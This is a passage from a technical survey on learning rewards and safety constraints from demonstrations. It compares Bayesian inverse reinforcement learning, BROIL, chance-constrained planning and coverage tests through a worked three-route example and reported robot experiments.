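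Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for any norm of the list of losses from each starting state, but this argument only covers a sum or weighted average of them. Suppose two rewards, X and Y, are equally probable and there are two starting states. In the first, action a loses 1 under X and action b loses 1.1 under Y. In the second, action c loses 1 under Y and action d loses 1.1 under X. Each action loses nothing under the other reward. The mean reward favours a and c, and the larger of their two losses is always 1. Choosing b and c loses nothing under X and at most 1.1 under Y, so the larger loss averages only 0.55, and an engineer who cares about the worst starting state can't rely on the mean reward.

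Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the most probable reward to the posterior mean. In their example, five states form a chain with most of the reward at the right-hand end, and the observer sees the demonstrator try to move right from every state. The policy for the most probable reward matches the demonstrator's, but the policy for the posterior-mean reward stays in the leftmost state. This is consistent with the theorem because the Boltzmann likelihood allows for mistakes, so the posterior includes rewards that conflict with the demonstrations, which affect the mean.

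On one set of 24 × 24 grids, with the correct prior, the most probable reward gave a policy loss of 0.16 and the posterior mean gave 2.21. The difference was much smaller on the other grids. With an exact posterior, the mean couldn't do worse on average, so the large gap probably comes from a chain that hadn't run for long enough, or from a likelihood that gave too much probability to mistakes, given that the demonstrators were optimal.

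### What averaging does to a constraint

Averaging the sampled forbidden sets gives each cell a probability of being forbidden. A planner can't enforce a probability as a hard constraint, but it can give each cell a penalty of p times that probability. The theorem then applies exactly, because penalties are negative rewards, but the loss it minimises allows reward to offset violations.

Suppose a shortcut gains 2 points and there is a 1% chance that its cell is forbidden. If the penalty for entering a forbidden cell is p, the mean penalty is 0.01p, so the planner takes the shortcut whenever p is below 200. That is the right decision if p measures the actual loss from entering a forbidden cell, but if the rule is absolute, p is an invented number that determines how much risk the planner accepts.

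When the penalty is inferred, its size depends mostly on the prior, because the demonstrations barely limit how large it can be. *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control* (Chou, 2022) gives a grid example in which a penalty consistent with the demonstration produces unsafe paths when the start or the goal changes.

An infinite penalty has the opposite problem. A cell forbidden in just one of 10,000 samples then has an infinite mean penalty, so the planner avoids every cell that any sample forbids.

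### Rounding and the most probable set

An engineer can turn the average back into a forbidden set by forbidding every cell whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5. This ignores the relationships between cells, so it may produce a set with zero posterior probability. Suppose a wall crosses a road nine cells wide and has one gap, which is equally likely to be in any of the cells. Each cell is forbidden with probability 8/9, so a threshold of 0.5 closes the whole road, although every posterior sample contains a gap. If the row instead contains a single obstacle, equally likely to be in any cell, each cell is forbidden with probability 1/9 and the same threshold removes the obstacle.

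The most probable set is at least a possible constraint, but its probability may be low. Suppose the demonstrations provide no information about 50 cells, each of which is forbidden independently with probability 0.1. The most probable set contains none of them, yet the probability that all 50 are permitted is only 0.5%. A path across 20 of these cells is safe under this set but has an 88% chance of entering a forbidden cell.

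Both methods can fail in the three-routes problem too. With a prior probability of 0.1 for each cell, A's cell has a 47% chance of being forbidden after one observed trip by route B. Rounding at 0.5 permits A, and so does choosing the most probable set, which is the empty one, with a probability of 0.474 against 0.423 for {A}. Under either method, the traveller takes route A despite the 47% chance that it breaks the rule.

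### Risk-averse optimisation for rewards

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, developed a method called BROIL for engineers who find the mean too optimistic and the worst case too cautious. It maximises a weighted sum of a policy's mean return over the posterior and its conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the posterior:

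η · E[ w·μ(π) ] + (1 − η) · CVaR_α[ w·μ(π) ]

With η = 1, this is Ramachandran and Amir's rule. With η = 0 and α = 0.95, only the worst 5% of the posterior counts.

In the example with a gain of 2 and a 1% risk, suppose the shortcut earns 10 and the safe route 8. The worst 5% of the posterior consists of 1% in which the shortcut earns 10 − p and 4% in which it earns 10, so the average is 10 − p/5. With η = 0, the planner takes the shortcut only if the penalty p is below 10. The limit rises to about 19 with η = 0.5 and to 200 with η = 1. Risk aversion makes the planner more cautious, but its choice still depends on the assumed penalty.

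BROIL is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Its main variables are the expected discounted numbers of times, u(s, a), that the policy takes action a in state s. Any non-negative u corresponds to a real policy if it balances the flow through every state:

Σ_a u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ_s′,a′ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′)

where p₀ is the distribution over starting states. The return under sampled reward rᵢ is the inner product rᵢ·u, which is linear in u. The conditional value at risk also has a linear form. For N samples with probabilities pᵢ, it is the maximum of

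σ − (1/(1 − α)) Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ, subject to zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢ·u and zᵢ ≥ 0

where zᵢ is the amount by which the return under sample i falls short of a level σ that the program also chooses. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of each action. On a 9 × 9 grid with four actions and 2,000 samples, there are only 2,325 variables. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. When the states are continuous or the dynamics are unknown, the linear program isn't available, and *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) optimises the same objective by gradient steps on the policy.

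In one experiment, a factory had to decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive, especially for old machines. The policy for the mean reward never replaced parts. With η = 0 and α = 0.99, the policy always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes did so in younger ones. Intermediate settings greatly improved the worst outcomes while slightly reducing average return.

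Another experiment is closer to a constraint problem. A single demonstration stayed on the white cells of a grid, which left the penalty for entering red cells uncertain. The policy for the mean reward cut through the red cells. With η = 0, the most risk-averse setting, the policy still crossed one red cell, because some sampled rewards also penalized white cells heavily and made a long white path risky. It avoided red cells completely only when Brown and colleagues measured its return relative to the demonstrator's. Even the most risk-averse setting can therefore produce a policy that enters a cell that might be forbidden, and Brown and colleagues state that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

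### Where the linear program breaks

BROIL works only if the return under each sample is finite and linear in u, and a hard constraint violates both conditions. Under a sampled forbidden set, a policy's return is its nominal return if it never enters the set and minus infinity if it might enter. A single sample with a return of minus infinity makes both the mean and the conditional value at risk minus infinity. Only policies that never enter any of the sampled sets therefore have a finite score, whatever the values of η and α.

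A plain quantile works better here because the return that a policy exceeds with 95% posterior probability stays finite as long as the policy obeys the rule under more than 95% of the posterior. Brown and colleagues avoid quantiles because quantiles don't measure how bad the worst cases are and are NP-hard to optimise. The first objection doesn't matter if all violations are equally unacceptable, but the second still applies.

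The difficulty appears when the engineer tries to write the quantile rule in terms of u. Each sampled set Cᵢ needs a variable bᵢ that is 1 if the policy may enter the set and 0 if it may not:

Σ over (s, a) in Cᵢ of u(s, a) ≤ bᵢ/(1 − γ), and Σᵢ pᵢbᵢ ≤ ε

The visits in a whole trajectory add up to 1/(1 − γ), so bᵢ = 1 removes the restriction. Every bᵢ must be a whole number, so this is an integer program. With 1,000 equally weighted samples and ε = 0.05, there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose the 50 sets to ignore. Software can often find a good choice without trying them all, but it isn't guaranteed to finish quickly.

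The planner also uses the samples to choose which constraint sets to ignore, so it tends to exploit gaps in the samples. The engineer should estimate the violation probability again with fresh samples before trusting the 5%.

This program counts a sampled set as violated even if the policy has only a tiny chance of entering it. If slips are unavoidable, there may be no policy that satisfies the program. Limiting the expected number of violations instead keeps the program linear and allows rare slips, but it requires more caution when violations cluster, and it needs the adjustment for discounting described earlier.

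If the policy can randomise, a limit on the violation probability of a single trip can still allow a high violation probability over many trips. In the three-routes problem, a traveller could take route A on 5.6% of trips and route B on the rest. Since A's cell is forbidden with probability 0.89, each trip has a 5% chance of a violation, and the traveller gains an average of 0.11 points. Over 100 trips, the traveller will almost certainly take A at least once, so the chance of at least one violation is about 89%. The integer program prevents this because it counts A's cell as entered however rarely the policy goes there. Limiting the violation probability over all the trips together would also work.

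### Planning with a belief over constraints

For box-shaped obstacles, the planner from Chou and colleagues limits the joint violation probability without sampling. It chooses a trajectory together with a region of possible values for the constraint's unknown parameters, such as the positions of an obstacle's edges. The region consists of non-overlapping boxes and must contain at least 1 − ε of the belief's probability. The trajectory must be safe for every value in the region.

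Suppose an obstacle's right-hand edge is between 2 and 4 metres from a wall, with every position equally likely. A path 4 metres from the wall is certainly safe. A path at 3.9 metres is safe if the edge is between 2 and 3.9 metres from the wall, which has a probability of 95%, so a 5% limit on the probability of violation allows it. With several uncertain edges, the region of edge positions for which a path is safe has several dimensions. The planner only considers regions made of a fixed number of boxes, so it may miss a lower-cost path, but any plan it returns meets the limit if the belief about the edges is correct. The method can also search for the path with the lowest violation probability or the lowest ratio of cost to the probability of being safe.

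The main limitation is that computation grows exponentially with the number of boxes. Chou and colleagues note this in their later work on Gaussian processes, and add that an irregular obstacle such as a tree would need far too many boxes.

A simpler approach is to obey every possible constraint at once, which a planner can approximate by avoiding every cell that any sample forbids. The planner becomes more cautious the longer the sampler runs, because a cell with a 1% probability of being forbidden is forbidden in at least one of 100 independent samples with probability 0.63, and in at least one of 1,000 almost certainly. If the demonstrations leave much of the map uncertain, the planner may find no path at all. A longer run can then produce a worse plan, even though it describes the posterior better.

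Chou and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated quadrotor that carried a payload of unknown weight near an obstacle of unknown width. The quadrotor had 30 time steps to reach its goal, too few to satisfy every possible constraint. Their planner chose a path over all the possible obstacles, which risked exceeding the unknown thrust limit, and prepared alternative plans in case that happened. With true constraints drawn at random from the belief, it averaged 0.54 violations. A planner that kept adding sampled constraints until no path remained averaged 1.30, and one that avoided only what was certainly forbidden averaged 9.10.

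In a maze with five partly known obstacles, the belief-based planner used an average control effort of 1.28. A planner that stayed safe under every possible constraint used 6.29, and an optimistic planner that explored as it went averaged 5.51. These differences are large, but the test drew the true constraints from the belief itself. This guarantees that the belief is right, which an engineer can't count on.

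Much of the improvement comes from updating the belief during the trip. A robot with a sensor can approach an uncertain cell and turn back if the way is blocked. In the three-routes problem, with a prior of 0.5, a traveller who could check A's cell before entering would gain two points with probability 0.11 and lose points by turning back with probability 0.89. The check is worthwhile if the loss from turning back is less than about a quarter of a point. A planner that commits to a whole route in advance can't benefit from the check.

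Updates can also show that the model itself is wrong. In the robot-arm experiment, the arm hit a box that was not evident from the demonstrations. No single box-shaped obstacle could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method added another box to its model and planned again. Learning by collision is tolerable when the result is a gentle bump, but not when a rule must never be broken. For the maze, where the quadrotor could see two metres ahead, Chou and colleagues required it to avoid states from which a collision would be unavoidable.

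### The rules on the three routes

The table shows which route each rule picks after one observed trip by route B, assuming the traveller must commit to a single route. In the last column, route B is closed to the traveller but was open to the demonstrator.

| Rule | Prior of 0.5 | Prior of 0.1 | Prior of 0.5, B closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mean return, penalty of 3 | B | A | A |
| Forbid cells with a probability above 0.5 | B | A | None |
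| Obey the most probable set | B | A | None |
| Best return over the worst 5% of the posterior, penalty of 3 | B | B | A |
| Violation probability of at most 5% | B | B | None |
| Lowest violation probability | B | B | C |
| Obey every possible set | B | B | None |

All the rules agree in the first column, so checking whether a policy copies the demonstrator on the original task would not distinguish them. With the lower prior, three of them choose a route with a 47% chance of violating the constraint. The two rules that use a penalty must always choose a route, so when B is closed they choose A, which has the highest score despite an 89% chance of violating the constraint.

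A result of "None" is useful because it means the evidence doesn't support any route at the chosen level of risk, so the traveller should stay at home or ask someone about the cells. Choosing the route with the lowest violation probability gives route C, which still has a 51% chance of violating the constraint, so this method also needs an upper limit on that probability.

For an absolute rule, the best default is to limit the joint probability of violation, because the engineer can state the acceptable risk directly instead of inventing a penalty. When the posterior is narrow, it is reasonable to first try obeying every sampled constraint set. If this produces a path with nearly as much reward as the best nominal path, there is little reason to solve the harder problem of limiting the joint probability.

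### Staying within demonstrated behaviour

By restricting new policies to mixtures of demonstrated ones, Lindner and colleagues avoid the posterior altogether. Their method allows any policy whose feature counts are a weighted average of the demonstrators'. If the true costs are linear in the features and every demonstrator stayed within the budget, the new policy does too, because its expected cost is the same weighted average of theirs:

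J(π) = Σ_k v_k J(π_k) ≤ Σ_k v_k · budget = budget

where the weights v_k are non-negative and sum to 1. The allowed region has flat sides, so linear inequalities describe it and a standard algorithm for constrained problems can find the best policy inside it. The proof works for a hard constraint as well, since a weighted average of zero visits is zero.

Lindner and colleagues also proved that no larger region can be guaranteed safe without more assumptions. For any policy outside the region, some possible constraints are consistent with all the demonstrators having behaved optimally, yet the policy violates them. A Bayesian method can approve more policies only because its prior and likelihood make some of those constraints improbable.

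Restricting the policy to this region reduces the reward it can earn. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that the learner can only replay what experts did before and may do very badly on a new task. This is true when every state and action has a separate feature. With broader features, such as speed and distance to other cars, a new manoeuvre can have the same feature counts as a mixture of old ones. In the driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues used demonstrations of left and right turns to find a safe policy for going straight on. The method needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns, and when the optimiser found no policy within the region, the car stopped before the junction and earned nothing.

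The loss shrinks as demonstrations become more varied. If the demonstrators are optimal for rewards that are linear in the features and come from the same distribution as future tasks, the expected loss falls to zero as the number of demonstrators grows. The region also adapts to new dynamics, because the method recalculates which policies have acceptable feature counts. On grids where the moves became more predictable, the method stayed safe, but replaying the demonstrated policies did not.

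Kim and colleagues learn a single constraint that explains the experts' behaviour on every task in a varied set. This constraint can permit behaviour that no expert showed, but learning it requires knowing the experts' rewards. Identifying a linear constraint exactly can also require as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 324 on a 9 × 9 grid with four actions.

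### Q-learning with unknown constraints

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) proposes SafeQIL for robots with continuous states and unknown dynamics. SafeQIL changes how an agent learns its Q-values, without inferring a constraint. A classifier estimates the probability φ(s) that a state s comes from the demonstrations. The agent's reward at each step is φ(s) times the task reward plus 1 − φ(s) times a safety reward of log φ(s). The safety reward is −0.7 when φ(s) is 0.5 and −4.6 when it is 0.01.

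SafeQIL also discourages the agent from giving an action in an unfamiliar state a higher Q-value than the demonstrated action in a similar familiar state. In the three-routes problem, this would cap route A's value at route B's value of 8, so the agent would no longer prefer A for its extra two points. Papadopoulos and Vouros proved a bound of this kind for states labelled either safe or unsafe. The bound isn't guaranteed to hold for the classifier's probabilities, so the algorithm adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a Q-value exceeds its cap.

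The experiments used 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks and three random seeds for each method. The table gives the average reward per episode, followed by the average safety cost. The variational method comes from *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the unconstrained agent used the same underlying learning algorithm as SafeQIL.

| Task | SafeQIL | Variational method | Unconstrained agent | Human |
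|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent, and it usually kept more reward than the variational method. But the human demonstrators had no violations on any task, and they earned more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four. The evidence for the cap is mixed. Removing it lowered the average cost on the goal task from 34 to 29 but made the results vary much more between seeds.

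SafeQIL is practical where planning against thousands of sampled sets is not, and it can teach an agent to return to familiar states after it leaves them. But it treats unfamiliar states as suspect whether or not the demonstrator had a reason to go there, so it doesn't capture the difference between 0.89 for A's cell and 0.51 for C's. φ measures resemblance to the demonstrations, not the probability that a state is permitted, so an engineer would have to estimate the finished policy's violation probability separately.

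## Testing a bound and deciding whether to gather more data

An estimated violation probability is only as reliable as the prior, the model of the demonstrator and the sampler that produced it. An engineer can test all three in simulation, where the true constraint is known, before relying on the estimate in a real task. The test also helps the engineer decide whether more demonstrations would be useful.

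### Running a coverage test

A coverage test measures how often a stated bound holds on problems with known answers. For constraints, it has five steps:

1. Draw a true forbidden set from the prior.
2. Simulate demonstrations by an agent that obeys it.
3. Run the sampler, choose a policy and compute its bound, exactly as in the real task.
4. Check the bound against the true set.
5. Repeat a few hundred times and count how often the bound held.

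The engineer should first simulate with the same prior and demonstrator model that the sampler assumes. If a 95% bound holds much less than 95% of the time in this test, the computation probably has a fault, such as a chain that hasn't run long enough. The engineer should then repeat the test with a different prior for the true sets, and after that with demonstrators who don't behave as the model assumes. With 200 repeats, a bound with 95% coverage will usually hold in 92% to 98% of them, so the test can detect large faults but not small ones.

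A single repeat can't confirm a violation probability of 5%, because a fixed route either breaks the rule or doesn't. The engineer has to group repeats with similar stated probabilities and find what share of the policies in each group broke the rule. In the three-routes problem, we can calculate these shares exactly. The table covers the repeats in which the demonstrator makes one trip, by route B.

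| What the engineer assumes | What is true | A's cell forbidden: stated / actual | C's cell forbidden: stated / actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.5, inverse temperature 1 | The same | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| Prior 0.5, inverse temperature 1 | Prior 0.1 | 0.89 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.10 |
| Prior 0.1, inverse temperature 1 | Prior 0.5 | 0.47 / 0.89 | 0.10 / 0.51 |
| Prior 0.5, inverse temperature 5 | Inverse temperature 1 | 0.99995 / 0.89 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

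The third row is the dangerous one because an engineer who accepts a 10% risk would come close to approving route C, which breaks the rule half the time.

A procedure that always gave a violation probability of 100% would never understate the risk, but it would be useless. Brown and Niekum therefore also measured how far their bounds on policy loss exceeded the true loss. For constraints, the engineer can make a similar check by counting how many safe policies the procedure rejects.

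### Careless demonstrators

Brown and Niekum used 200 random grids to test the bounds when the sampler's model of the demonstrator was wrong. At each step, the simulated demonstrator took an optimal action with probability 0.8 and a random one otherwise. When the sampler's inverse temperature was set above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound from feature counts. At 50, they were even tighter but often fell below the true loss. A value of 50 is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrators.

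Suppose a random action lowers the demonstrator's return by 0.2. The model assigns that action about a seventh of the best action's probability at an inverse temperature of 10, but only 1/22,000 of it at 50. At 50, the sampler therefore draws rewards that make the random action look deliberate more often.

The same mistake can do more harm when inferring constraints. Under a hard likelihood, one accidental violation permanently rules out the possibility that a cell is forbidden. Suppose A's cell is forbidden, the observer knows that the cells on B and C are harmless, and the demonstrator chooses as if nothing were forbidden on one trip in 20. The chance that at least one trip goes through A's cell is 36% after ten trips, 89% after 50 and 99% after 100. More demonstrations therefore make the engineer more likely to approve the forbidden route.

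The opposite error is to treat a mistaken detour as evidence of a ban. In the last row of the table, the engineer thinks there is about one chance in 22,000 that A's cell is permitted, when the true figure is 11%. A false ban can reduce reward and also hide a real ban. If the engineer knows that exactly one of the cells on A and C is forbidden, and concludes that it is A's, they will consider C almost certainly safe, although its cell is forbidden in 11% of such cases.

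A finite penalty reflects both how severe the rule is and how often the demonstrator lapses, so an engineer may prefer to model the lapses separately by giving the demonstrator a small probability of ignoring the rule on each trip. With a lapse rate of 5%, ten trips by route B and one by route A favour a ban on A's cell by about 36 million to one.

The engineer still needs values for the lapse rate and inverse temperature. Brown and Niekum leave the choice of inverse temperature for future work, and Trinh and colleagues suggest estimating it in a calibration stage before collecting demonstrations. When inferring constraints, the calibration tasks should include a tempting shortcut that the demonstrator knows is forbidden, so that the engineer can count how often the demonstrator takes it.

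### Which errors more data can reduce

More data can mean a longer run of the sampler or more demonstrations, and these reduce different errors.

| Source of error | Longer sampler run | More demonstrations of the same task | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few posterior samples | Helps | No effect | A better sampler |
| Poorly known dynamics or demonstrator's policy | No effect | Helps | Exploring the environment |
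| Overestimated reliability | No effect | Can make it worse | Calibration tasks |
| Cells the demonstrator has no reason to enter | No effect | Helps very little | New tasks or labels |
| Stopping distance mistaken for part of the obstacle | No effect | No effect | A vehicle with different dynamics |

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, analysed errors in estimates of the dynamics and the expert's policy, and proved an upper bound on the resulting error in an inferred cost. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each state-action pair, apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes roughly four times as many visits. Their first algorithm explores wherever the bound is largest, observes what the expert would do in each state it visits, and stops when the bound reaches a chosen accuracy.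 A more efficient version explores only with policies that could still be optimal.

The guarantee is too loose to use as a practical stopping rule. One example is a 9 × 9 grid with four actions, γ = 0.9, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and forbidden actions that gain at least 0.1. For an error of 0.1 in the expected total cost at 95% confidence, the formula requires about 4 trillion visits to every state-action pair. In the paper's grid experiments, policies approached the expert's performance with far less data.

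The guarantee also covers only the constraints needed to explain the expert's behaviour. On two of the four test grids, the overlap between the inferred and true constraints levelled off below a perfect match. Yue and colleagues explain that the missing constraints did not affect the expert's behaviour. An engineer could therefore meet their stopping condition and still not know whether a cell is constrained, if that constraint would not change what the expert does.

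### Stopping when the policy is good enough

An engineer doesn't need to recover the whole reward or constraint if the remaining uncertainty wouldn't change the policy much. Trinh and colleagues used this idea to build a stopping rule for learning rewards. After each demonstration, the robot bounds the 0.95 quantile of its policy's loss, on a scale where a random policy's loss is 1. It stops asking for demonstrations when the bound falls below a threshold such as 0.3.

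They compared this rule with two simpler ones. One stops when the policy hasn't changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy correctly predicts held-out demonstrations. On simulated grid and driving tasks, the new rule's decisions were almost always correct, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out test. Waiting for the policy to stop changing took slightly fewer demonstrations but was much less accurate. A policy that isn't good can still stay the same if the latest demonstrations are all alike.

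Eleven volunteers then taught the robot, with a threshold of 0.3. On the grid, they had to demonstrate actions in 22% of the states under the new rule, compared with 45% when waiting for an unchanged policy and 64% with the held-out test. They rated the resulting policies slightly higher, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. On average, 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal. In separate simulations, the rule wrongly indicated success less than 5% of the time until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, which is above both of the volunteers' averages.

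An exact posterior remains valid whenever the engineer decides to stop gathering demonstrations. But each check of the bound has its own sampling error, so checking after every demonstration makes an accidental pass slightly more likely, just as testing several policies does. The engineer should confirm the final result with a fresh, longer run of the sampler.

For constraints, the engineer can stop gathering data only when the violation probability is below its limit and the bound on lost reward is small. In the three-routes problem, route B is certainly permitted after one trip, but the 0.95 bound on its lost reward is 2, because there is an 11% probability that A's cell is permitted too. A second trip by B lowers that probability to 1.5% and the bound to zero. The engineer can then stop, although the probability that C's cell is forbidden is still 52%.

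The value of another answer can also be estimated directly. After one trip by B, knowing for certain whether A's cell is forbidden would be worth about 0.22 points (0.11 × 2) per future trip. Someone with 1,000 trips to make should be willing to give up about 220 points to find out. Learning whether C's cell is forbidden is worth nothing while B is open, because the traveller wouldn't take C even if it were allowed.

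### Choosing a confidence level for the constraint

Subramanian and colleagues propose a stopping rule specifically for constraints. The engineer chooses a confidence level λ and a target reward. A neural network compares each trajectory with every demonstration to fit a Beta distribution over the trajectory's feasibility. The method takes the 1 − λ quantile of this distribution and trains a policy under the resulting constraint. If the policy earns less than the target reward, the engineer gathers more demonstrations. Subramanian and colleagues claim that the inferred constraint is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ.

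The experiments covered five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks, with 50 runs of each. At a confidence level of 70%, the violation rate fell below 30% for every robot except an inverted pendulum, which was difficult for all the methods. For a walking robot at 80% confidence, the rate fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and more demonstrations led to higher rewards. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward.

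The confidence level therefore adjusts caution, but these experiments don't test the claim about strictness. Suppose the inferred constraint always misses one forbidden cell, which the policy enters on 10% of trips. The constraint is never as strict as the true one, yet the 10% violation rate would appear to support a confidence level of 90%. A coverage test would draw many true constraints and count how often the inferred one forbids everything the true one forbids. Subramanian and colleagues instead repeated each task with the same true constraint.

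There is also little reason to read the Beta distribution as a posterior. Training uses no prior and maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations, which depends on the Beta distribution only through the chosen quantile. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(320, 80) both have a 10% quantile of 0.77, so they would fit equally well at 90% confidence, although one corresponds to eight observations and the other to about 400. A flexible enough network could even produce the same constraint at every confidence level by adjusting the two parameters.

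The network's design probably prevents this. Each demonstration contributes at most one count towards a trajectory's feasibility. If the counts are simply added together, the highest possible 10% quantile is 0.977 with 100 demonstrations and 0.992 with 300, which would explain why the constraint relaxes with more data. But the counts measure resemblance to the demonstrations, not how tempting a route was, which is what separates A from C.

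Subramanian and colleagues checked the network's predictions on 500 trajectories, half of them feasible. The predicted feasibilities matched the true labels better than the earlier variational method's did for four of the five robots, and about as well for the pendulum. This supports the predictions, but not the width of the Beta distribution. Their method also assumes that demonstrators never make mistakes, and they state that it can't guarantee zero violations.

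Setting the target reward too high is also risky. Suppose an engineer sets a target of 9 in the three-routes problem, where only route A can reach it and A's cell is forbidden. The procedure will keep collecting demonstrations as long as the inferred constraint is correct, and will stop if the constraint becomes wrong enough to allow A. A high reward can come from a more precise constraint or from one that misses a forbidden cell, so the engineer needs to check separately for violations before stopping.

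### Choosing the next demonstration

If more data is worthwhile, the engineer can often choose which demonstration to request. Trinh and colleagues' method for inferring rewards selects the state where the bound on the policy's loss is highest and requests a demonstration from there. This reduced the share of states that needed a demonstration by about 13%. Papadimitriou and Brown suggest that queries about constraints could account for severity by using the margins between ranked groups, but they haven't tested this.

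*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* chooses start and goal positions for a robot instead. It assumes that demonstrators take locally optimal paths. A path that bends where a straight line would be shorter must be touching an obstacle, so each bend shows where part of the boundary is and which way it faces. The method fits its Gaussian process to these points and then repeats a cycle:

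1. Draw several possible constraint functions from the process.
2. On the boundary of each, find the point where the process is most uncertain.
3. Choose a start and a goal so that the best path between them should touch the boundary near that point.
4. Request the demonstration and fit the process again.

The boundary may bulge outwards or curve inwards at the chosen point, so the learner tries one pair of positions suited to each case.

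With a simulated quadcopter, the method correctly classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2% when the positions were random, so its error rate was about a seventh as high. For a simulated unicycle and three obstacles, its accuracy was between 99.6% and 100%, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random positions. Its lowest reported accuracy was 97.6%, for a point mass avoiding a rectangle, where random positions gave 96.9%. The method also worked on a real robot arm, but there is no accuracy figure for that experiment because the space had seven dimensions.

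These tests used demonstrations without mistakes, and they measured whether the classification was correct, not whether the stated uncertainty was accurate. A request for more data can also be unsafe, because the method accepts positions with a 55% posterior probability of being safe, and some starting positions with only 30%. A person or a separate check should therefore be able to refuse a request.

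Testing the most uncertain point can waste a demonstration. After one trip by route B, C's cell is the most uncertain, at 0.51, but learning about it has no value while B is open. If B closes and staying at home earns 0, learning about C's cell is worth about 2.4 points per trip, compared with 1.1 for A's. The engineer could then ask the demonstrator to choose between C and staying at home, since one such choice is far more informative about C than many more trips by route B.

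### Building unsafe examples from a model

When no demonstrator is available, an engineer can get more out of existing demonstrations by simulating what the demonstrator could have done instead. Zhang and colleagues' method does this without recording any real violations. It learns the robot's dynamics from safe demonstrations, takes stretches of 24 consecutive steps, and creates 64 variations of each by adding random noise to the actions. It then predicts the reward of each variation, including an estimate of the reward after the stretch ends. If the predicted reward is higher than that of the demonstrated actions, the method treats the variation as unsafe.

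The same reasoning makes route A suspicious when a demonstrator takes B. Zhang and colleagues proved that a variation with higher reward must break the rule at some step if the demonstrator is globally optimal and the predictions are exact. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, so they checked the selected variations against the true constraints of five simulated walking and running tasks, and found that between 92% and 100% contained a real violation. The length of the simulations mattered because a change in the robot's actions takes time to affect its position. In the half-cheetah task, none of the selected variations broke the rule at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last.

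Zhang and colleagues mainly compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data but needs additional recordings that may include violations. In four mazes, they measured how closely the inferred forbidden region matched the true one by dividing the area the two regions shared by the total area they covered. Their method averaged 0.71 on this measure and ICSDICE averaged 0.43. On the five walking and running tasks, policies trained with the constraints from their method had 35% to 97% fewer violations. Violating steps per 1,000 fell from 88 to 3 for an ant with a speed limit, and from 83 to 54 for a half-cheetah.

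A network trained only on the simulated examples was good at ranking states by risk, but it set the threshold so low that it rejected every state in the test data. Training only on the optimality of the demonstrations usually permitted too much. The combined method came closest to the true share of permitted states, though it permitted too few on all five tasks. Its policies still broke the rule on up to 74 steps per 1,000. A constraint that forbids too much overall can still miss some forbidden states, and the trained policy may not follow the constraint exactly.

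The method also depends on knowing the nominal reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a neural network's estimate, violations in another ant task rose from 15 to 89 steps per 1,000. Training the network to match the slope of the reward as well as its value reduced violations to 67.

For an engineer who wants a posterior, the method has the weakness of treating every selected variation as unsafe, however small its advantage. If the demonstrator takes route B by mistake, the method labels A unsafe, while the posterior leaves an 11% chance that A is permitted. The engineer could instead use the simulated trajectories to estimate Z(C), the sum over permitted alternatives in the likelihood, and keep the demonstrator's inverse temperature in that likelihood. The evidence that a variation is unsafe would then be stronger the larger its advantage. Errors in the learned dynamics would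 still affect the result, so the coverage test should simulate demonstrations with the best available dynamics and run the inference with the learned ones.
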